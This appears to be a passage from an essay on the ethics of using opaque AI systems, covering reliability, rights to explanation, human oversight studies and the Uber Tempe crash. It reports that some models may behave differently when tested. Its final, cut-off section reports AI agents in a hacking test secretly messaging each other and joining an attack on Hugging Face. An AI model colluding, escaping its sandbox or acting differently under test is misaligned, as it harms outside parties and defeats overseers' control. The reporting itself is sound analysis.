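| *No One to Blame* | Knowledge of how the system reaches decisions | The people around the system, while the system itself cannot be responsible, opaque or not |

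## Moral arguments: when may people use a system that no one fully understands?

A hospital considering diagnostic software has to make its decision before any patient has come to harm. It needs to know how much evidence is enough, and whether it owes patients anything besides good results. It can't settle the decision by working out who would be to blame if something went wrong.

### The argument from reliability

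Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady people's moods since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. Hardly anyone thinks these doctors acted wrongly, because long experience had shown that the drugs helped. If a good record can justify giving someone a drug that nobody understands, it can presumably also justify using software that nobody understands.

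Explanations can also mislead. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. Where theories are this unreliable, it may be better to rely on whatever has performed best in tests.

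Some authors conclude that it may be a "lethal prejudice" to prefer medical AI that clinicians can interpret when it is less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, which gives designers a reason to build them. An accurate system does no good if clinicians ignore it. But this reason would disappear if clinicians came to trust opaque systems, so it doesn't show that they shouldn't trust them.

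In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the argument from reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism. They wrote it for computer simulations, most of which Humphreys considered essentially opaque. The theory follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow if it made one today. Under computational reliabilism, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody could follow its steps.

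The scientists still need grounds for thinking that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four:

- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness:** models with different structures agree. For example, researchers compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with one that represented whole local populations.
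- **History:** similar simulations have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists vouch for the simulation, which is weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Some of these give less support to trained networks. No one can verify that a network solves the right equations for recognising a cat, because nobody has written such equations. Agreement between several networks also means little if they all learned from the same faulty data.

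Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their face. The difference might reflect, for instance, whom the police arrest or how the pictures were chosen.

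When people use AI as an adviser, they need to know how well the person and the system do together. A common standard is complementarity, which means that the two together make fewer errors than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that a pair can meet this standard and still perform badly. If a doctor misses 40% of tumours, the software misses 35% and the two together miss 30%, they meet the standard but still miss too many tumours to reassure patients. A pair can also do well on average but poorly for one group of patients. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as only one piece of evidence that a pair is reliable.

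### When a good record is good evidence

Past performance is a good guide only if new cases resemble the old ones, people notice errors, and the system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Aspirin meets all three conditions fairly well, though not perfectly. Health authorities began only in the 1980s to warn parents that children who take aspirin for flu or chickenpox risk Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness.

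A system's predictions may also be accurate but unsafe to use for the decision at hand. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) describes a neural network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Researchers hoped it would help hospitals decide whom to send home. But when they trained a simpler, readable model on the same data, it rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and they inferred that the network probably did too. Those patients had done well because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The predictions were accurate for patients who got the usual treatment, but using them to decide who could go without it could have been deadly, so the researchers kept the network out of use. The readable model let them find the problem without sending asthma patients home and counting the deaths, which would have been unethical.

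Ensuring that new cases resemble the old ones is much harder with a general chatbot, because users can ask it anything, and harder still with an AI agent, which may work in settings that its developer has never seen. Aspirin has the same active ingredient as it did in 1900, but an AI system may change. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

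Aspirin works the same way in a clinical trial as in ordinary use, whereas some language models can apparently recognise tests and may behave differently in them. A network that screens retinal scans for eye disease is more like aspirin. The argument from reliability is strong for such a network if its weights are fixed, the clinic's patients resemble those in the trials and doctors later check a sample of its results, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose agent.

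### Are people any less opaque?

A manager who rejects a job applicant on a hunch may be unable to explain the hunch. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides their argument into two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues point out that people often make up their reasons after deciding. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues also think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

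Hill disputes the second premise, arguing that human opacity is stable and much the same from one person to another, while AI systems vary widely and change fast. Nobody can say exactly how a driver recognises a child in the road, but people know from long experience when drivers tend to fail. An AI system might fail in ways no person would, or discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is an argument about reliability, since it depends on how long a record people have of each kind of decision maker. It is weaker against a narrow system that has done one job, unchanged, for years. Hill also calls human decision processes safe, though they have led to disasters such as the two world wars.

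A different reply is that people can be asked for reasons and held to them. Suppose a loan officer refuses Nadia a loan and tells her that her income is too irregular. If the next applicant has an equally irregular income and gets a loan, Nadia can complain, and a manager can make the officer explain the difference. This works even if the officer was really acting on a hunch, because the stated reason now limits what the officer can fairly do.

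A language model can also produce a reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer, as when Anthropic's model described carrying the 1. Nothing ensures that its later decisions will be consistent with that reason either. But the bank could check those decisions against the model's stated reasons and overrule any that conflict. So this advantage of human decision makers comes largely from the institutions around them, which can extend some of it to software.

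### A refused loan

Now suppose a neural network rejects Nadia's loan application, and the bank can't say why. The bank can show that 3% of the customers the network approves fail to repay, compared with 5% when its staff decided. Has the bank wronged her?

Müller argues that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want a justification, not only a causal explanation. A full list of the network's multiplications would explain in one sense why Nadia was refused, but it would give her no reason to think the refusal was fair. He thinks the people who use an AI system, rather than the system itself, should be able to justify the decisions they base on it, and that they should meet a higher standard when more is at stake.

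According to *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), Nadia loses informed self-advocacy if the bank gives no reasons. This includes having a say in an institution's rules, planning how to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. Without reasons, Nadia can't argue that the bank treats self-employed people unfairly. She doesn't know whether to pay off her credit card or wait a year. She also can't discover that the bank has confused her with another Nadia who has large debts. Vredenburgh thinks informed self-advocacy matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't reasonably avoid, so a film website owes nobody an explanation for its recommendations.

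On this view, the bank can wrong Nadia even if she really would have failed to repay the loan. In that case she had no claim to the money, and the refusal may have saved her from worse debt, but she still can't check the decision or improve her chances next time. That seems to wrong her, though less than refusing her because of someone else's debts would.

The bank's figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the people who got loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the network approves 600, of whom 18 fail to repay. The bank never learns what the other 400 would have done. If 200 of them would have repaid in full, its record would look the same. The bank therefore can't see its wrongful rejections, which are the errors people have most reason to complain about. It could lend to a random sample of the people the network rejects and see how many repay. Otherwise,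 giving applicants reasons is one of the few ways to find these errors, because applicants can point out reasons that are false or irrelevant.

Whether a reason is relevant depends on the purpose of the decision. Sullivan compares two systems that use a person's postcode. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra cancer screening because they live on old industrial land. But a judge who refuses parole because many people from the prisoner's neighbourhood reoffend has given a poor reason. Even if the statistic is true, the prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what they personally would do, and Nadia could make much the same objection to the bank.

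Vredenburgh wants institutions to give the general rule and the reasons for it, rather than a full account of each decision. The bank might say that it refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income, because such borrowers often default, and that Nadia's would be 46%. People who know the general rule can sometimes spot a serious mistake without reading the code. The Australian government used software that looked for benefit fraud by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would wrongly appear to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while out of work.

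A neural network may not follow any rule that short. Vredenburgh suggests that institutions can make decisions with a complex system and explain them with a simpler model that imitates it. But she says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and the simpler model's answer will sometimes differ from the network's. If the answers differ in Nadia's case, the bank will give her a false reason, and she may spend a year paying off her credit card for nothing. The bank could avoid this by using the simpler model's answer whenever the two differ, though its decisions would probably be less accurate.

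Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Nadia's case partly supports their view. If an independent reviewer could correct the bank's mistakes, and the bank published advice that helped people qualify, she might not need an explanation of her own refusal. She has a stronger claim to be able to plan and to contest the decision. But for most people, an explanation is the only practical way to do either.

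### Meaningful human control

Explanations mainly help the people a system affects. The people who run it also have to keep it under control. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
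- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a driverless bus carries patients around the grounds of a hospital whose staff care more about safety than about the timetable. The bus tracks that priority if it slows down for a man on crutches even when it is running late. It fails to track the priority if it has learned to slow down for white coats, because doctors kept walking in front of it during training, and doesn't slow down when a visitor in a dark coat steps out.

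Omar manages the bus service. Tracing holds if he knows that the bus performs badly in snow and that a collision could kill someone, and accepts that a victim's family would rightly hold him responsible. It fails if Omar accepts responsibility but only the manufacturer's engineers know about the problem with snow, and they regard accidents as the hospital's business, because then no one both knows about the problem and accepts responsibility.

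Neither condition requires anyone to know how the bus's network turns camera images into braking. A rider can meet both conditions without knowing anything about the horse's brain. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also thinks that partial or indirect control is enough for responsibility. He largely sets aside the question of knowledge, because he thinks people who use AI where lives are at risk should foresee the danger. But foreseeing the danger is not enough, because Omar can foresee that a bus might hit someone and still not know when to keep it in the garage.

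For tracing, Omar needs to know enough to set effective limits. He should know in what conditions the bus fails, how badly it fails, what warning he would get and how long he would have to stop it. He can learn this from tests and accident reports. Knowledge of the mechanism is more useful as evidence of tracking, because a bus that slows for white coats behaves the same as one that slows for people as long as only doctors cross the road. Engineers could find the difference by looking inside the network or, if they thought to try it, by having someone cross in a dark coat.

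### Judgement as a limited resource

Wood and Rebera set a similar minimum for military commanders. Their default is not to use an opaque system. A commander should not use one without knowing roughly how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they would be. A commander who knows a little more may use it within limits, for example only in a certain area and for a certain time.

Wood and Rebera's more unusual idea is that a commander can use up her capacity for judgement. She might be able to handle the present threat but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. If simpler systems and other officers can't take on enough of the work, she may hand part of it, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system and save her judgement for decisions that need it more. Wood and Rebera picture this capacity as a meter running from 100 to 0. They argue that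 a commander who has delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary.

Aiming for exhaustion would discourage lazy delegation, but it is dangerous. A commander who plans to have no energy left by evening can't cope with a surprise then, and tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. Her exhaustion is also no evidence of whether the system works. Wood and Rebera do require her to expect the system to improve matters, but her evidence for that has to come from its record. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who picks up on subtle cues. This is a plausible way to learn a system's habits, provided that nobody replaces the system every few months.

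### Costs to people outside the decision

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, discusses harms to third parties. After a plane crash, investigators read the flight recorder and may piece the wreckage together in a hangar. Future passengers benefit from this work, partly because a possible cause can justify precautions even if investigators only fail to rule it out. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states led to its output, so people learn less from the failure. The company that uses the model gets the savings, while some of the harm falls on whoever suffers the next failure. Schliesser also expects institutions such as courts to do more to manage opacity, just as people may be losing the skills to do so.

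He writes that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder. In one respect, though, their failures are easier to study than plane crashes. If a company has kept the weights, the full prompt and the settings, investigators can repeat the computation as often as they like and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do with a crash. They may learn which words triggered the failure without learning what other inputs would trigger it. If the company keeps no such records, investigators cannot do even this, and the company saves very little money.

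### Severity, reversibility, speed and who bears the risk

How much people need to understand before they use a system depends on what its errors would do, and to whom.

| Use | Severity of an error | Can people undo it? | Time to step in | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Trivial | Yes | Plenty | The viewer |
| Screening for eye disease | Possible loss of sight | Often, if a later check catches it | Weeks | The patient, who also stands to benefit |
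| Loan decisions | Serious | Often, if the applicant can contest it | Days or weeks | Mainly the applicant, when the bank wrongly refuses |
| A weapon that selects its own targets | Death | No | Seconds, or none | People who never agreed to it |

The more severe the possible harm, the better a system's track record has to be. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is fine for film recommendations, but a hospital bus that makes 100 trips a day and hits someone on 1 in 1,000 trips would hit someone every ten days on average. If errors can be reversed, people can gather more evidence more safely by starting on a small scale and correcting errors as they find them.

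How fast a system acts determines when people need to understand it. Wood and Rebera describe security software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake does little harm if a guard looks at the video before acting. But if the same software controls a weapon that is out of radio range, no one can call off the attack, so whoever sent the weapon had to foresee the error before launch. Wiener's warning about understanding that comes too late applies most directly to this second case.

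People may accept a risk for their own benefit, as patients do when they take lithium. Patients need to know what the drug tends to do to people like them, but not how it works. Pedestrians near the hospital bus have not accepted its risks, so Omar owes them stronger evidence of safety than he would need before riding in it himself.

Leaving an opaque system switched off can also be dangerous. A ship's crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. If automatic interceptors are the only defence fast enough, the crew have good reason to use a well-tested system that none of them could explain. Nadia's bank is under no such pressure. If it replaced its network with a published rule that did only as well as its former staff, it would make about twelve more bad loans in every 600, but Nadia would know what to change before she applied again.

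## Experiments and surveys on users, overseers and the public

Studies of members of the public and professionals have found little support for two assumptions behind many proposals for governing AI. The first is that people who receive information about a system will understand it, and the second is that people who understand it can correct it. A published rule would help Nadia only if she understood it, and Omar can keep the hospital bus safe only if he notices when it goes wrong.

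### A visible formula and an overpriced flat

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Some versions of the model used eight inputs instead of two. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

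People who were shown the short formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its advice no more closely than people who were shown the eight-input model as a black box. On average, both groups would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Judging from the reported statistics, the gap was fairly small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment (1,250 participants) and about 0.3 in the second (750 participants and lower prices).

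Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every flat before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, half of 800 people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The gap returned among people who didn't see the warning, but nearly disappeared among those who did. Even then, seeing the formula didn't make people better at correcting the model.

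The formula was still useful to the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom flat because they could see from the formula that the model would misprice it. So knowing how the model worked helped people looking for faults in advance, but not people pricing one flat after another.

### Explanations written by language models

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher when charts about an AI system's decisions came with explanations written by a language model. But people can feel that they understand a system when they don't, so these ratings are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

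Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from an AI system, of which exactly four were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups of 25 saw different things alongside the answer. (The middle column of figures follows from the other two.)

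| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was correct | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the usual kinds of explanation persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. An argument for the answer made people accept more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of correct ones by more, so their judgements improved slightly. Arguments on both sides look best, because people accepted fewer wrong answers with them than with no explanation. However, each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of six or seven points in accuracy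 could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations made people much more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time.

Palod and colleagues also summarise *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which used general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or contradicted itself. A reader can follow up a source or notice a contradiction without knowing how the model works.

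### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the method. People rated their understanding of things such as zips and can openers on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question about how each one worked, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and a later analysis estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

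*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts produce the result. For example, somebody who does up a zip every morning feels that they know how it works because they know how to use it. The cause of this illusion of understanding is still unsettled. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so people may become more modest about their knowledge in general instead of noticing a particular gap.

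In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people using an AI system. Participants acted as private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a model that combined 100 decision trees. In the version with explanations, colours showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependants had lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points.

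The 107 online participants rated themselves 4.33 out of 7 on average before they saw the colours and 4.75 afterwards. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After seeing their scores, they lowered their average rating to 3.64, below the initial 4.33.

This is good evidence of overconfidence, but weaker evidence of Rozenblit and Keil's illusion, which becomes apparent when people try to explain something. Writing an explanation did not significantly change the online group's ratings, and anyone who learns that they got three of eight questions right will probably think less of their understanding. The illusion was clearer among another 40 people, who took part under supervision and spent longer on the tasks. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they wrote their explanations,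 before they saw any score.

Chatbots may strengthen the illusion even when the subject is not AI. In an experiment that Aslanov (2025) presented, 102 university students explained how things such as zips work. Beforehand, one group questioned a chatbot that gave prepared answers, a second read the same texts directly, and a third got no help. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, the chatbot group's ratings of their own explanations fell furthest below what they had predicted. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who read the texts directly. Since both groups received the same texts, the difference seems to come from getting them through a chatbot.

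### Guessing from one answer what else a model can do

Most users ask a model a few questions and decide from its answers what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

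For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the changes followed a pattern, and a small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would cause them. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Reacting more to wrong answers is sensible when judging a person, since somebody who fails an easy sum will probably fail a hard one. But language models often fail where a person would not. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly answered a question about saving and spending but got a piece of basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

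Vafa and colleagues use an example to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable kind that students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second succeed at the harder calculus trusts it with all three subjects. If questions on the three subjects are equally common, a third of the second model's answers are wrong.

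They then looked for this effect in eight real models. For each model, they estimated how confident people would be that it would answer a question correctly after seeing one of its earlier answers, and compared this with whether it did. A score of 1 would mean complete confidence in every right answer and none in any wrong one. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a small model called Alpaca came first with 0.392.

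That reversal is weak evidence. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures imply that, on questions the model fails, people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca 61%. Vafa and colleagues used 500 pairs of questions, so this gap may be chance, and GPT-4 still came first when wrong answers counted nine times as much. The participants were also judging unnamed models, and all eight real ones are now old. The study is better evidence that people are overconfident about both weak and strong models. People are no better at predicting where a stronger model will fail, although it fails less often.

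*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's average predictions were substantially more accurate for other people's choices than for an AI system's. The figures for other people came from a separate experiment with 300 participants.

### People as a check on algorithms

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to check their decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. The least demanding restrict only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply by having an official approve everything. Others let the official overrule the algorithm. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

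Green argues that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. When police in London used live facial recognition, they judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrule algorithms, but often to lock up defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

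A reviewer can catch real errors and still increase the total number. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches a third of these errors corrects about 17 cases. If the same reviewer also overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 new errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a test in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the mistakes researchers had planted in them.

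Wrong advice can also lead people to misjudge cases they would have got right by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These doctors evidently knew how to read a mammogram, so more medical knowledge would not have been enough to protect them. The figures probably overstate the danger in a real clinic, where doctors might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

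Training seems to make users less easily swayed by AI systems. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about 91% lower odds of being swayed by the AI system's risk estimates. With so few residents, the true effect could be much smaller.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

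There is less sign of blind copying in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a statistical test could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. But they may have ignored it, and we can't tell from similar notes whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

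Human review sometimes works. Green mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. A newer and clearer case comes from debt claims in court. If a person sued over a debt never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should first check that the creditor's documents are in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that uses citations to help people with this check.

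With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and time spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. These comparisons by requirement are based on 204 paired observations.

The task probably explains much of this success. A reviewer with a citation can quickly check whether a debtor's address is in the file, but a radiologist who doubts a suggestion has no equivalent source to check. The trial also measured how well people and the assistant did together, not how often people caught the assistant's mistakes.

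Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm for important decisions. That seems right, given how much results differ between mammograms and court files. He adds that if officials must often overrule an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is persuasive when errors are common, but it may still be worth paying a reviewer to catch rare and terrible errors if tests show that the reviewer can catch them.

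### Accuracy or an explanation?

Members of the public say they want AI systems they can understand. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found this in seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Understanding the system mattered more to people when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between a system they could understand and a more accurate one, they tended to choose accuracy, even under those conditions.

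Two 18-member citizens' juries in the UK gave a more mixed answer after spending five days considering systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that the jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. One reason they gave was that explanations give people a chance to learn and improve their prospects, which is much the same as Vredenburgh's argument about planning.

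Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, though they had far longer to think than questionnaire respondents do. Neither study shows which explanations are worth having. People may value explanations because they expect them to help with spotting mistakes, but explanations mostly didn't help with this in the experiments with flats and exam problems.

### Whom people blame

In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to divide the blame for hypothetical crashes in which a partly automated car kills a pedestrian. In some cases a person drove and the machine could step in, and in others the roles were reversed. The researchers varied who made the mistake, and also asked how much blame industry deserved. An earlier version of the study appeared as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018).

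People put more blame on a driver who stepped in unnecessarily and caused the death than on one who left the car on its course. In other cases both drivers made a mistake, because the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second failed to step in. When one driver was human and the other a machine, people consistently blamed the machine less, whichever was the main driver. When both were human or both were machines, people blamed them about equally, so the order in which they acted can't explain the difference.

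Such surveys measure what people believe about blame and can't establish who deserves it. Participants may have excused the machine because they think a machine can't be guilty of anything, or because they expect more of a person. Neither reason would excuse a manufacturer that knowingly sold a faulty car.

The results help to predict how a jury might decide. Awad and colleagues warned that the public may react too weakly to faults in the automated part of a car. Juries setting the standard one crash at a time could therefore be too lenient on manufacturers, so the researchers suggested that safety standards for such cars may have to come from legislation.

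## Incidents, court cases and statutes

Courts and accident investigators must reach a decision even when the facts are incomplete. Their findings about real incidents help test the philosophical arguments because they often cover who knew about a danger, when they knew, and who could have prevented the harm.

### The safety driver in Tempe

A crash much like the imaginary ones in Awad and colleagues' survey happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A car that Uber was testing was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if anything went wrong, was in the driver's seat.

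In its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds before the impact from the car's data. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

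The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second because Uber's engineers had added a delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. They had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever their system was driving. People had chosen the delay and the rule about discarding old positions, though the labels may have come from a trained network. Anyone at Uber could have found out, by asking, what the car would do about a pedestrian away from a crossing.

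The Tempe police concluded that Vasquez had been watching the talent show *The Voice* on her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave her inattention as the probable cause and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, had warned senior colleagues by email that the test cars were having too many accidents and that some drivers lacked proper training.

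Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled them. The light went out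 when the plant signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

Vasquez fits this description only partly. She had a brake pedal, and watching the road was most of her job, so she seems to have met both the control and epistemic conditions for being responsible for not watching it. But Uber could foresee that someone who sits alone for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself will stop paying attention, and it had more ways to prevent this than she did. The fact that nobody else faced charges is much easier to object to than her conviction.

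### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each AI agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice program by exploiting a particular weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

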